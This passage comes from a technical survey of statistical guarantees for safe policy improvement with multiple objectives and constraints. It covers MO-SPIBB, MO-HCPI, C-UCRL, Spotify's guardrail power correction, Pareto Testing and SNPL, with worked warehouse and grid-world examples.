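In the single-objective method this holds automatically, because the search can always fall back on the baseline. With several objectives it holds only for the weighted sum, so each objective needs its own constraint. The constraint is stricter than the claim, since it rules out a small loss in one state even when a larger gain on the same objective in another state would offset it.

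#### The tolerance in Proposition 3.1

Proposition 3.1 of the MO-SPIBB paper states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every objective i and every state x,

vᵢ(π, x) − vᵢ(π₀, x) ≥ −ε · v_max / (1 − γ),

where vᵢ(π, x) is the true value of policy π on objective i from state x. This is weaker than the claim that the reward improves. It says that no objective gets worse by more than a tolerance, and the tolerance can be huge. In Satija and colleagues' grid world, γ is 0.99 and reaching the goal earns 1,000 points once. Taking v_max as 1,000, a setting of ε = 0.1 allows a loss of 10,000 points, ten times what the policy could possibly earn.

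The proof also has a gap. It applies a theorem from Soft-SPIBB to each objective separately, and that theorem requires the error in the baseline's estimated action values to be at most e times v_max. Nadjahi and colleagues derived this bound from Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to averages of independent observations. Scholl and colleagues point out that an action value computed from an estimated model isn't such an average. The larger error term in MO-SPIBB doesn't fix this, because the error for one state-action pair also includes the errors for all the pairs that may follow it. If every pair has the same e, the set Ξ only limits the action-value error to e · v_max/(1 − γ). The tolerance then becomes ε · v_max/(1 − γ)², which is 100 times larger at γ = 0.99.

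Scholl and colleagues repaired the single-objective theorem by estimating each action value directly, as the average return that followed each logged use of the action. If these returns are independent, Hoeffding's inequality applies and the factor 2^|X| disappears. An operator could extend the repair to d objectives by dividing δ among them, which gives the same error formula as for the rewards. In the table's example, ten objectives would have an error of 0.48, compared with 1.25 for the shared set. For this step, dividing δ is better than sharing one set unless there are more than 2¹⁰⁰ objectives. The shared set is still useful for evaluating policies other than the baseline, or costs the operator adds later.

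Even the repaired guarantee is loose. Scholl and colleagues ran the corrected algorithm 10,000 times on the boat problem, with a million logged steps each time. The worst 1% of runs scored 32.1 on average, above the baseline's 29.5, but the guaranteed score was only 21.5.

### The grid-world experiment

Satija and colleagues tested MO-SPIBB and MO-HCPI, their importance-sampling method with one test per objective, on 100 randomly generated 10×10 grids. The agent had two objectives, to reach the opposite corner quickly and to avoid pits. Each baseline mixed the optimal policy with random movement, and each data set held 10, 50, 500 or 2,000 trajectories of at most 200 steps. They counted a run as a failure if the new policy did worse than the baseline on either objective.

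| Method | Failure rate at δ = 0.1 | Improvement over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the weighted sum only | High at every data size | Ignores losses on single objectives |
| Add the advantage constraints | High with little data, then falling | Ignores uncertainty in the estimates |
| MO-HCPI | Below 10% at every data size | Grows with the data |
| MO-SPIBB | Below 10% at every data size | Grows with the data; larger than MO-HCPI's when ε is tuned |

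The second row shows that the advantage constraints alone aren't enough, because the estimated advantages are unreliable when there are few trajectories. Limiting departures from the baseline prevents most of the remaining failures. With ten trajectories spread evenly over the grid, each pair has at most five visits, e is about 5.6, and at ε = 0.1 the policy can shift by less than one percentage point. With 2,000 trajectories, it can shift by about 13 points.

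The low failure rates are encouraging, but they don't confirm Proposition 3.1, because its tolerance is so wide that none of these runs could have exceeded it. The rates are also averages over many grids and baselines, while an operator needs the approval guarantee to hold in one particular warehouse.

The choice of ε matters more than the theory suggests. With fixed settings, ε = 1 led to more failures than ε = 0.1. For the tuned comparison, Satija and colleagues tried eight values from 0.0001 to 5 on one random grid, discarded those that made the policy worse on either objective, and kept the one with the largest improvement. They tuned MO-HCPI's estimator the same way. Such tuning requires an environment with known true returns, which an operator with only logged data doesn't have. The operator could use a simulator of the warehouse instead, but the safety of the chosen ε would then depend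 on the simulator's accuracy.

By contrast, δ has almost no effect on MO-SPIBB. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 in the grid world reduces e by only 1.4%, because 2¹⁰⁰ dominates the logarithm. In an experiment on treating sepsis, with 752 states and records from 20,954 patients, Satija and colleagues set δ to 1, which gives no formal guarantee, and tuned only ε. When the user put weight only on survival, maximising the weighted sum raised the estimated survival score from 64.8 to 97.7 but also raised the penalty for rarely used treatments from 13.6 to 27.6. MO-SPIBB reached a survival score of 66.1 and kept the penalty at 13.4. This is evidence that staying close to the doctors' policy protects both objectives, but that protection came from ε and the advantage constraints rather than an error budget.

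### Known transitions and unknown costs

Zheng and Ratliff (2020), in *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, study the opposite case, where the transition probabilities are known but the reward and m costs are not. Their example is a Mars rover whose movements engineers can predict, though they don't know which places are hazardous. The algorithm, C-UCRL, learns online, so it acts in the live system while it collects data. It uses the upper end of each confidence interval for both reward and costs, which makes it optimistic about reward and cautious about costs. After t steps and N visits to a pair, each interval extends

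√(ln(|X||A|(m + 1)π²t³ / (3δ)) / (2N))

on either side of the estimate, where π is the number 3.14. The factor m + 1 is the Bonferroni split among the k claims. Zheng and Ratliff then divide each claim's share again, among all pairs of state and action, all possible visit counts and all times. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that C-UCRL runs stays within all the cost limits, provided that the baseline it starts from does too.

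Adding costs barely widens the confidence intervals here as well, even without the factor 2^|X|. With 100 states, four actions, δ = 0.1 and 100,000 steps, going from one cost to nine makes the intervals only 1.8% wider. But the bound on the reward lost during learning grows roughly in proportion to m, because the algorithm must leave a safety margin on every cost.

An operator with only logged data can't run C-UCRL, but it can use the same accounting if it knows how the robots move and only has to estimate the costs.

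### One band for a whole return distribution

Importance sampling also allows a kind of sharing. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, bound the whole distribution of a return instead of only its average. For near-collisions, the operator estimates the probability that a trip under the candidate policy has at most ν of them:

F̂(ν) = (1/n) Σⱼ w(τⱼ) · 1[R(τⱼ) ≤ ν],

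where w(τⱼ) is the importance weight of trip j and the last factor is 1 if the trip had at most ν near-collisions and 0 otherwise. The operator computes a confidence interval for this probability at K chosen values of ν and divides δ among them. Because the true probability can only rise with ν, the K intervals also limit it everywhere in between. The result is a band that contains the whole distribution with probability at least 1 − δ.

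The operator can use this band to bound the average number of near-collisions, the number that 95% of trips stay below, and the average over the worst 5% of trips. These bounds all hold together without using any more of δ, and the operator can add others after seeing the data. This is useful when the average is acceptable but a few very bad trips would not be.

However, the band describes the distribution of only one return, so it doesn't cover damaged parcels or energy use. The operator needs five bands to publish bounds for all five warehouse claims. If the bands share the failure probability equally and each uses ten values of ν, each band gets 1% and each interval gets 0.1%. If the operator only has to decide whether to deploy, each band can use the full 5%, and each interval gets 0.5%.

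## How conservatism grows with the number of constraints

Adding claims makes a procedure more conservative in two ways. If the operator divides δ among the claims, every lower bound gets looser. Even if the operator tests every claim at the full δ, a good policy is more likely to fail at least one test when there are more of them. The operator can measure both effects by how much more data it needs than for a single claim.

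### Wider bounds when δ is split

Suppose the operator splits δ = 0.05 equally among k claims. The last two columns show the factor by which the operator must increase the number of trajectories to keep each bound as wide as it was with one claim.

| Claims | Share per claim | One-sided normal critical value | Data for equal width, normal bound | Data for equal width, Hoeffding's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
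| 1 | 5% | 1.645 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 1.960 | 1.42 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 1% | 2.326 | 2.00 | 1.54 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 2.576 | 2.45 | 1.77 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 2.807 | 2.91 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 3.291 | 4.00 | 2.54 |

A hundred claims need four times as much data as one claim, because the tail of the normal distribution falls roughly as e^(−z²/2). Making an error k times rarer raises z² by about 2 ln k, and the data needed for a given interval width grow in proportion to z². Going from one claim to ten raises z² by 3.9, and going from ten to a hundred raises it by 4.2. Adding a second claim therefore requires 42% more data, and adding an eleventh requires less than 3% more.

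For Hoeffding's bound, the multiplier is ln(k/δ)/ln(1/δ), which is 1.77 for ten claims. It grows more slowly than the normal bound's multiplier only because Hoeffding's bound is already so wide for one claim. Even in its most favourable case, where half the values lie at each end of the range, it is 2.45 standard errors wide, compared with 1.645 for the normal bound. Nine more claims add 4.6 to the square of that width, which is a larger increase than for the normal bound but a smaller percentage. With ten claims, Hoeffding's bound still needs 1.6 times as much data as the normal bound in this case. Importance weights make the gap much larger, because the range of the weighted values is usually many times their standard deviation.

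The empirical Bernstein inequality has an extra term that grows faster with the number of claims k than its square-root term does. In the bound from Cho and colleagues given earlier, the first term grows with the square root of L = ln(3k/(2δ)) and the second with L itself. Going from one claim to ten raises L from 3.4 to 5.7, which increases the first term by 30% and the second by 68%. In the earlier warehouse example with ten junctions, 2,500 trips and a range of 110, the second term rises from 0.45 to 0.75, for a cost that lies between 0 and 1. Both terms depend on L/n, so 68% more data restores the original width. The extra term makes the bound much wider, but the data needed to keep the same width still grow only with the logarithm of k.

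The normal column is too optimistic for skewed costs. With 2,500 trajectories and a skewness of 5, the correction used earlier gives an error rate of about 0.12% for a bound with a nominal rate of 0.05%. The error rates of a hundred such cost bounds would add up to about 12% instead of 5%.

### A lower pass rate when every claim must pass

An operator that only has to approve or refuse can avoid these wider bounds by testing every claim at the full δ, but a good policy still has to pass every test. The FDA gives the example of two independent endpoints that each have an 80% chance of success. Both succeed only 64% of the time, so the agency suggests giving each about 90% power. It advises companies to think carefully before using more than two co-primary endpoints, unless the extra ones are clinically very important.

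Schultzberg and colleagues extend the calculation to ten independent guardrails. If each has 80% power, all ten pass with probability 0.8¹⁰, or just under 11%. Splitting δ across the ten tests without collecting more data would reduce each test's power to 46%, and all ten would then pass about once in 2,000 attempts.

Spotify's remedy is to divide the acceptable chance of refusing a good change, called β, among the tests. With G guardrails and at least one success metric, each test must have power of at least

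1 − β/(G + 1).

The extra 1 stands for the whole group of success metrics, because only one of them has to pass. The proof again uses the union bound, now applied to missed passes. If each of the G + 1 parts fails with probability at most β/(G + 1), the chance that at least one fails is at most β, however the parts are correlated. In the warehouse's terms, G + 1 is k. For ten claims and β = 20%, each test needs 98% power. If the tests are independent, all ten pass 82% of the time, compared with the 80% target, so the correction is only slightly larger than necessary.

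The operator can work out the sample size from the sum of two normal quantiles. A test with critical value 1.645 has 80% power when the true margin is 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.49 standard errors. For 98% power, the margin has to be 1.645 + 2.054 = 3.70 standard errors. If the operator also splits δ among ten claims, the margin has to be 2.576 + 2.054 = 4.63 standard errors. The margin in standard errors grows with the square root of the number of trajectories, so the number of trajectories needed is proportional to the square of these sums.

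| Claims | Power needed per claim | Data for an 80% pass rate, every test at full δ | Data for an 80% pass rate, δ split equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 90% | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 96% | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 98% | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 99% | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 99.8% | 3.3 | 6.2 |

The table assumes that all claims have the same true margin in standard errors. With ten claims, the operator needs 2.2 times as much data because all of them must pass, and splitting δ raises this to about 3.5 times.

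Spotify can run an A/B test for longer, but an operator with a fixed set of logs often can't collect more data. The operator can still use the calculation when searching for a candidate. With ten claims tested at the full δ, the operator should look for a candidate with true margins of about 3.7 standard errors on each claim, even if this means giving up some reward. Importance weights also vary less for a candidate that stays closer to the baseline, which reduces the standard errors of all the claims.

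### Spotify's simulation

Schultzberg and colleagues tested the power correction on Spotify's full release rule. Each simulated experiment had five success metrics, five guardrails, two metrics monitored only for deterioration, and two quality checks. The data came from a normal distribution with known variances, and each setting had 100,000 repetitions. The target was a wrong-release rate of at most 5% and at least an 80% chance of releasing a good change.

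They compared three designs:

1. With no correction, every test had a 5% error rate, and each success and guardrail test had 80% power.
2. With only the error rates corrected, each success metric had a 1% error rate, and the tests for deterioration and quality shared 5% among 14 tests. The guardrails stayed at 5%, and power stayed at 80%.
3. With power corrected as well, each success and guardrail test had about 97% power.

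The paper describes the second design as dividing 5% by ten for both success metrics and guardrails, but the published rejection rates fit 1% and 5%.

A good change improved all the success metrics and left the guardrails as they were. A change with no effect left every metric where it was, so releasing it was a mistake. The correlations were either 0 or 0.99:

| Metrics with correlation 0.99 | Good change released: no correction | Error rates corrected | Power corrected too | No-effect change released: no correction | Error rates corrected | Power corrected too |
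|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 32% | 86% | 4.7% | 1.6% | 4.2% |
| Success metrics only | 21% | 27% | 84% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| Guardrails only | 62% | 76% | 95% | 11.3% | 3.6% | 4.5% |
| All ten | 62% | 76% | 95% | 5.1% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

(The paper's results swap the labels of the two mixed cases, but the rejection rates show which is which.)

When the guardrails were independent, all five passed 33% of the time in the first two designs, matching the expected 0.8⁵. This is the main reason those designs released so few good changes. The second design did slightly better because its tests for deterioration and quality raised fewer false alarms. In the uncorrected design, the four additional metrics and checks alone raised a false alarm in 18% of experiments. The power correction brought the release rate above 80% in every setting.

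The power correction also made Spotify more likely to release a change with no effect, raising the rate from 1.6% to 4.2% with independent metrics. In the second design, at least one success metric appeared to improve by chance in 5% of experiments, but the weak guardrail tests blocked most of those releases. Stronger guardrail tests blocked fewer of them. A low rate of wrong approvals may therefore only reflect a shortage of data, and isn't a reason to relax the individual tests.

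When only the guardrails were correlated, the uncorrected design released 11.3% of the changes that had no effect. The five independent success metrics gave it five chances of a false improvement, and the correlated guardrails usually passed together.

In a third scenario, each guardrail was exactly at the edge of its tolerance and no success metric improved. The wrong-release rate was close to zero with independent guardrails and at most 3.2% with correlated ones. The simulation didn't include a harder test of the approval guarantee, in which a change improves every success metric but breaks just one guardrail.

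### Why correlation raises the pass rate

Correlation between the tests affects how often they fail together, but not the error rate or power of any single test. Suppose a good policy faces ten tests, each with 80% power. It fails two of them on average, whatever the correlation. If the tests are independent, the policy fails at least one on 89% of data sets. If they are perfectly correlated, it fails all ten on 20% of data sets and none on the rest.

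| Correlation between the ten estimated margins | All ten pass, each with 80% power | Data for an 80% pass rate, relative to one claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 64% | 1.4 |
| 1 | 80% | 1.0 |

With full-δ tests, the operator gets this benefit without estimating correlations, because the critical value stays at 1.645. An operator that publishes joint bounds can benefit from correlation a second time, through the smaller sup-t critical value.

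A negative correlation also makes it less likely that both tests pass. With the plain importance weights considered earlier, the estimated margins for reward and a cost had a correlation of −0.71. At that correlation, if each test has 80% power, both pass about 60% of the time, compared with 64% if the tests were independent.

Since Spotify's power correction holds for any correlation, it asks for more data than necessary when the metrics are strongly correlated. In the simulation, it gave a release rate of 95% where 80% would have been enough. Schultzberg and colleagues suggest replacing the number of tests M with an effective number, using a method that Nyholt developed for genetics:

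M_E = 1 + (M − 1)(1 − V/M),

where V is the variance of the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. If every pair of tests has the same correlation ρ, this simplifies to 1 + (M − 1)(1 − ρ²). Ten tests then count as 7.75 at a correlation of 0.5 and as 2.7 at 0.9.

With all metrics correlated at 0.99, the method lowered the release rate of good changes from 95% to 87%, closer to the 80% target. But the release rate of changes with no effect rose to 5.6%, above the 5% limit, because Spotify also used the effective number to set the error rates of the success metrics. A warehouse operator with a single reward claim could use the effective number only to plan for power and leave every test at the full δ. With a poor approximation, the operator would then fail to approve some good policies, but the approval guarantee would not weaken. Schultzberg and colleagues found only a small saving for five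 success metrics and five guardrails unless the correlation was strong.

### When one thin margin matters more than the number of claims

A policy can't pass all its tests more often than it passes the hardest one. Dickson, Durrant and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy assessment in trials of complex and rare diseases*, simulated small drug trials with two outcomes. When each outcome had 72% power, both succeeded 56% of the time. When one had 87% power and the other 51%, both succeeded 47% of the time. The joint success rate fell even though the number of outcomes stayed the same, because the higher power on one outcome couldn't make up for the lower power on the other.

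Dickson and colleagues, who work at a statistical consultancy and favour a single test of the average effect, call the usual requirement unfairly strict. They calculate that if a drug has no effect on either of two outcomes with a correlation of 0.3, testing each at a two-sided level of 21.9% would still keep the chance of a false success at 2.5%. But a drug that clearly helps with only one outcome would pass both tests about 11% of the time, which is the same flaw as in the looser co-primary tests discussed earlier.

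The warehouse example also shows that the number of claims can have little effect on the pass rate. With the earlier true margins of 2.5 standard errors for the reward and 4.5 for each of four costs, the pass rate under full-δ tests is 80%, almost the same as for the reward alone. Adding 20 more costs with margins of 4.5 would lower it only to 76%, but adding a single cost with a true margin of 1.645 would lower it to 40%, because that cost would pass its test only half the time.

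When δ is split evenly across 25 claims, each gets 0.2%, and the critical value rises to 2.88. The pass rate falls from 54% with five claims to about 10%. The 20 extra costs are still easy to certify, but each one takes a share of δ, which makes the reward test harder to pass. An operator that splits δ should therefore be reluctant to add claims that nobody doubts, unless it gives them very small shares.

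A thin margin also requires more data. If a claim's true margin is halved while its standard deviation stays the same, the operator needs four times as many trajectories to certify it with the same power. Going from one claim to a hundred equally difficult ones under full-δ tests requires only 3.3 times as many. In Cho and colleagues' text-message study, the smallest estimated margin among all the policies and limits was about 0.008 standard errors, even with 13,000 observations. If that were the true margin, a single test would need about 1.3 billion observations for 80% power, so no way of dividing δ could make the claim practical to certify.

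Dividing β equally is also wasteful when some claims are easy. Because an experiment has only one sample size, every metric except the noisiest will in practice have more power than planned, as Schultzberg and colleagues point out. In the warehouse example, the four costs together fail less than 1% of the time, which leaves nearly all of the 20% for the reward. The figure of 1.9 times as much data for five claims applies only if they are all about equally difficult.

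If a noisy cost matters, fixing a wider tolerance in advance is usually better than dropping the cost from the list, because it increases the margin and keeps the test. Schultzberg and colleagues report that experimenters at Spotify hesitate to add a guardrail when it would require too large a sample. They argue that if people still look at the metric when they decide, leaving it out of the rule only makes the risk harder to control.

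### Up to 17 objectives, and beyond, in a grid world

Satija and colleagues tested how MO-SPIBB and MO-HCPI behave as the number of objectives d grows. They extended their grid world by adding d − 1 kinds of pits, each with its own cost. To keep the problem solvable, they allowed the policy from which they derived the baselines up to ten steps in each kind of pit, instead of two. The user's weights rewarded only reaching the goal, but the new policy had to do at least as well as the baseline on every kind of pit.

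The experiment used ten random grids, four baselines of different quality and between 10 and 2,000 trajectories, with δ = 0.1. With up to 17 objectives, the results resembled those for two. For some settings of ε, MO-SPIBB improved more than MO-HCPI while keeping its failure rate below δ. With more than 17 objectives, there was no clear trend, and both methods mostly returned the baseline.

Splitting the failure probability equally partly explains why MO-HCPI becomes more conservative as constraints are added. Going from two objectives to 17 raises the normal critical value from 1.645 to 2.52, so bounds of the same width need about 2.3 times as much data. The equal split can't explain MO-SPIBB's behaviour, because that method's error terms barely grow with d.

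A more likely cause is that fewer policies meet MO-SPIBB's advantage constraints, which apply to every objective in every state. Satija and colleagues also used these constraints to find MO-HCPI's candidates in their experiments, so the same difficulty affected both methods.

Adding such constraints can quickly rule out every improvement. With four actions, the policy in a state can change in three independent directions, because the action probabilities must add up to one. If each objective favours an independent, random direction of change, two or three objectives can always be improved together. With five objectives, this is possible in 69% of states, and with 17, in only about 0.2%. The grid's objectives evidently conflict less than this, since both methods could still improve on the baseline with 17.

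More data can help when a good policy exists but the tests are too weak to approve it. If no policy improves on the baseline without making some objective worse, returning the baseline is the correct decision, and neither a larger δ nor a better way of dividing it will help. To deploy a different policy, the operator would have to accept a small loss on some objectives, or require only that no objective gets worse overall, rather than in any single state.

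## Choosing among many candidate policies on the same data

The full-δ rule covers one candidate that the operator chose before looking at the test data. But a search usually produces many promising policies, and the operator may want to test them all and deploy the best one that passes. The operator must then correct for the number of candidates, N, but still not for the number of claims, k.

### Why the correction depends on N but not on k

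Suppose the operator has a fixed list of N candidates and tests every claim of every candidate at level δ/N. As before, a bad candidate passes all its tests with probability at most δ/N. By the union bound over the bad candidates,

Pr(at least one bad candidate passes) ≤ N × δ/N = δ.

The operator may then deploy any candidate that passes, such as the one with the highest estimated reward. The procedure corrects for the number of candidates because the operator needs only one to pass, but not for the number of claims, because a candidate must pass all of them. For the same reason, Spotify's release rule corrects for its success metrics but not for its guardrails.

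The table uses δ = 0.05 and five claims. The second column assumes that the candidates' estimates are independent and that each candidate falls just short on one claim and easily meets the rest.

| Candidates | Chance of a wrong approval, every test at 5% | Critical value at δ/N | Critical value at δ/(5N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.645 | 2.326 |
| 10 | 40% | 2.576 | 3.090 |
| 100 | 99% | 3.291 | 3.719 |
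| 1,000 | almost 100% | 3.891 | 4.265 |

The approval guarantee holds without also dividing δ by the number of claims. With ten candidates, that division would require 44% more data for bounds of the same width.

Assuming independence overstates the chance of a wrong approval when policies are evaluated on the same trips. If the ten candidates' estimates have a correlation of 0.9, the chance without any correction drops from 40% to about 12%, which is still more than twice the budget.

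N has to include every candidate the operator tests on these data, including those it later forgets about and any that engineers train after an earlier one fails. The correction still works if the engineers learn only that the previous candidate failed, because they could have written down in advance what they would try after each failure. They don't need to fix N in advance, since they can test the first candidate at δ/2, the second at δ/4, the third at δ/8 and so on, and these shares never add up to more than δ. If they also see the estimates and use them to design the next candidate, they are training on the test data, and correcting for the number of candidates is no longer enough.

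### Ten mixtures in MO-HCPI

The published version of MO-HCPI, which runs a separate importance-sampling test for each of d objectives, does not correct for choosing among several candidate policies on the same data. In their experiments, Satija and colleagues learned a policy from the training set, then blended it with the baseline in ten proportions, from 10% to 100% of the new policy. They tested all ten mixtures on the same test set and returned the best one that passed. They divided δ among the objectives but not among the mixtures.

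With two objectives and δ = 0.1, each test has an error rate of 5%, so a bad mixture passes with probability at most 5%. For ten mixtures, the union bound on the chance of a wrong approval is 50%, well above the paper's 10% guarantee. With 17 objectives, each test has an error rate of about 0.6%, so the chance of a wrong approval among ten mixtures is at most 6%. With ten or more objectives, dividing δ among the objectives, though unnecessary, makes up for not dividing it among the ten mixtures.

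The real error rate with two objectives is probably much nearer to 5% than to 50%, because the mixtures are so alike. Consider a problem with one decision per record, where the new policy has weight w and a mixture uses it with probability a. The mixture's weight is 1 − a + aw. If the operator measures the gain over the baseline on the same records, each record contributes

(1 − a + aw)R − R = a(w − 1)R.

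Both the estimated gain and its standard error are proportional to a, so all ten mixtures have the same standardised margin and the ten tests are effectively a single test. In the grid world, the tests differ because an episode can last 200 steps and the weight is a product of blended ratios.

Satija and colleagues observed failure rates below 10% at every data size, averaged over 1,200 runs. This is consistent with the mixtures behaving almost like a single candidate. It doesn't establish the guarantee, though, because a run that returned the baseline counted as a success, and probably few of the candidates were borderline ones that pass a test 5% of the time. The optimisation problem printed in the paper is looser than the experiments because it maximises over all policies that pass on the test set, which puts no limit on N.

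The published procedure uses a critical value of about 1.645. The operator can correct it either by choosing the mixture on the training set and testing it once at the full 10%, with a critical value of 1.28, or by testing all ten mixtures at 1% each, with a critical value of 2.33.

### Policies and outcomes in SNPL's bound

Cho and colleagues do correct for the number of policies. The finite-sample bound in their text-message study contains the logarithm

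L = ln(3|Π||S| / (2δ)),

where |Π| is the number of policies and |S| the number of outcomes with a limit. The two counts enter the formula in the same way, but there are usually far more policies than outcomes. The study had two outcomes and 2,949 policies. At δ = 0.1, the second outcome adds ln 2 = 0.69 to the logarithm, while going from one policy to 2,949 adds 7.99.

| What the bound covers | Logarithm L | Main term of the bound, in standard errors |
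|---|---|---|
| 1 policy, 1 outcome | 2.71 | 2.33 |
| 1 policy, 2 outcomes | 3.40 | 2.61 |
| 2,949 policies, 1 outcome | 10.70 | 4.63 |
| 2,949 policies, 2 outcomes | 11.39 | 4.77 |

The data needed for a given width grow in proportion to L, so covering all the policies takes 3.4 times as much data as covering one. An operator that only has to approve or refuse can leave out the factor |S|, but with 2,949 policies this saves only 6%.

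### Splitting the data or correcting for the search

The operator can avoid the correction by splitting the data into a learning part and a testing part, and testing only one candidate. When there are several outcomes, Cho and colleagues use the learning part to choose the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose lower bounds are all above zero. If no policy meets that condition, they choose the one whose smallest lower bound is highest.

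If the data are split between choosing a policy and testing it, each step uses only some of the records. With a half-and-half split, the standard error in the test is √2 times as large as on all the data. At δ = 0.05, this is equivalent to raising the critical value from 1.645 to 2.33, the value for a Bonferroni correction over five candidates.

The Bonferroni correction tests each of the N candidates at level δ/N and uses all the records both to choose a policy and to test it. *Learn then Test* applies this correction to a grid of settings for a prediction model. Its simplest version accepts every setting whose largest p-value is at most δ/N.

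Going by critical values alone, splitting looks better for any list of more than five candidates. But it can also fail because the learning part points to the wrong candidate. Take 100 candidates and δ = 0.05. Suppose each good candidate has one difficult claim, with a true margin of 4 standard errors on the full data, and meets the others easily:

| Candidates | Good policy approved, Bonferroni | Good policy approved, half-and-half split |
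|---|---|---|
| One good, 99 just short on one claim, independent estimates | 76% | 55% |
| All 100 good, with almost identical estimates | 76% | 88% |

In the first row, selecting on the learning part finds the good candidate only 62% of the time. In the second row, the choice of candidate doesn't matter, and the Bonferroni correction allows for 100 separate chances of error when there is really only one. Sup-t bounds computed across the candidates would account for this and approve a good policy about 99% of the time. Splitting therefore suits a list of similar policies when the operator doesn't trust the estimated correlations, and Bonferroni suits a varied list with a few good policies.

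### Testing candidates in a fixed order

An operator with a split data set can also apply the fixed-sequence method to candidates instead of claims. The operator tests the candidates in an order fixed beforehand, with every claim at the full δ, and stops at the first candidate that fails. The operator can then deploy any candidate that passed.

The order determines how useful this is, because one early failure blocks every later candidate. Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, choose the order from a separate part of the data. In the terms used here, the steps are:

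1. Split the data into an optimisation part and a testing part.
2. On the optimisation part, estimate every limited cost and every quantity to be improved. Keep only the candidates on the Pareto front, meaning those that no other candidate beats on everything.
3. For each remaining candidate, compute the largest p-value over its cost limits, still on the optimisation part. Sort the candidates from the smallest of these to the largest, so that the safest-looking comes first.
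4. On the testing part, test the candidates in this order at the full δ until one fails.
5. Among those that passed, choose the one that does best on the quantities without limits.

Keeping only the policies on the Pareto front removes candidates that are not worth testing. If two policies look equally safe but one earns less reward, testing that one has no benefit and could end the sequence early.

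Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues used the method to reduce the computation needed to run BERT, a language model that classifies texts. BERT can ignore unimportant words, skip its later layers or drop some of its internal units. Three thresholds control how much it does of each, and a grid of 18, 20 and 18 values gives 6,480 combinations. At δ = 0.1, a Bonferroni correction over this grid would require testing each combination at a significance level of about 0.0015%, with a critical value of 4.17.

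The experiment limited the loss of accuracy and minimised computation on five classification tasks, with 50 to 100 random splits of the data. Among the methods with a guarantee, Pareto Testing found the settings that needed the least computation, on every task and at every accuracy limit. One of the other methods sorted all the combinations by p-value without first removing the inferior ones. On one task, Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues also counted how often each method exceeded the limit on accuracy loss. Choosing the setting that needed the least computation and seemed to meet the limit, without correcting for the search, exceeded it in more than 10% of the splits, as did an uncorrected search using p-values. This is direct evidence that an uncorrected search can exceed the error budget in practice, even when neighbouring settings are very similar.

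The fixed order would also suit MO-HCPI's mixtures. The operator could test ten mixtures in order, from 10% of the new policy up to 100%, each at the full δ of 10%. The critical value would be 1.28, lower than the published procedure's 1.645, and the approval guarantee would hold for all ten. The operator would have to measure gains against the baseline on the same trips, because the first mixture's gain is small and the noise in a separate baseline estimate could hide it.

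### Noisy selection in SNPL

SNPL is designed to use every record both to choose policies and to test them, without correcting for all 2,949 candidates. It adds random noise to the choice so that no single record has much influence on which policies are selected. If the choice depends only weakly on the data, testing the selected policies on the same data is nearly as good as testing them on fresh data.

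Cho and colleagues make this precise with a definition from differential privacy, a field that studies how to publish statistics without revealing any one person's data. A selection rule is κ-stable if changing one record multiplies the probability of any selection by at most e^κ. (They write ε for κ.) If the rule is κ-stable, bounds on the selected policies are jointly correct with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the operator computes them at the smaller error level

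δ′ = (δ − u) · exp(−nκ²/2 − κ√(n ln(2/u) / 2)).

Here n is the number of records, and u can be any number between 0 and δ. The operator picks the u that makes δ′ largest. In the experiments κ was 0.1/√n, which reduces a budget of 10% to about 8.1%.

The selection itself has five steps:

1. Draw a random threshold from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around zero.
2. Go through the policies in turn. For each one, compute the lowest of its lower bounds over the limited outcomes and add fresh Laplace noise.
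3. Keep the policy if the noisy bound exceeds the noisy threshold. Stop after keeping a set number of policies, which was ten in the experiments.
4. Recompute the joint bounds of the kept policies at level δ′, without noise.
5. Among those whose bounds are all above zero, return the policy with the highest estimated reward. If there are none, return the baseline.

The final bounds have to cover only ten policies, so the logarithm falls from 11.39 to 5.91, and the main term of the bound falls from 4.77 to 3.44 standard errors.

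#### The text-message experiment

The data came from a randomised trial with about 1.2 million observations. The company had used most of them to construct the 2,949 policies, which left about 13,000 for choosing and testing. A policy had to improve retention without raising messaging costs by more than 50%. Cho and colleagues set the error level at 0.1 and ran 300 simulations at each sample size, drawing observations with replacement from the 13,000. They compared SNPL with a Bonferroni correction over all the policies and with three data splits, which used 25%, 50% or 75% of the data to choose a policy.

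With finite-sample bounds and 12,000 observations, SNPL returned a new policy in 99.3% of the simulations, while the best alternative did so in 34%. Its average gain in retention was 150% higher than the best alternative's. SNPL's advantage was smaller with asymptotic bounds. At 1,000 observations, it returned a new policy about 50% more often than the next best method, but at 4,000 the Bonferroni correction produced the larger average gain. Neither SNPL nor Bonferroni returned any policy that broke a limit.

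#### How much the noise leaves of the selection

The noisy selection probably contributed little to these results. The noise in step 2 has an average size of 4 × 10 × B/κ, where B is the most that one record can change a policy's lowest bound. Outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and each message option had probability one half, so the finite-sample formula makes B at least 8/n. The average noise is therefore at least 3,200/√n, or about 29 at 12,000 observations, while the bounds being ranked lie roughly between −1 and 1. If the experiments followed the published formulas, each policy was selected almost at random. Reducing the average noise to 0.01 would take at least 100 billion observations.

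An operator could get the same benefit more simply by drawing ten policies at random before looking at the data and applying a Bonferroni correction for ten. This needs no allowance for stability, so the logarithm would be 5.70, slightly better than SNPL's 5.91. Drawing at random works well if most of the policies are good, which was probably true here because the company had designed them using over a million other observations.

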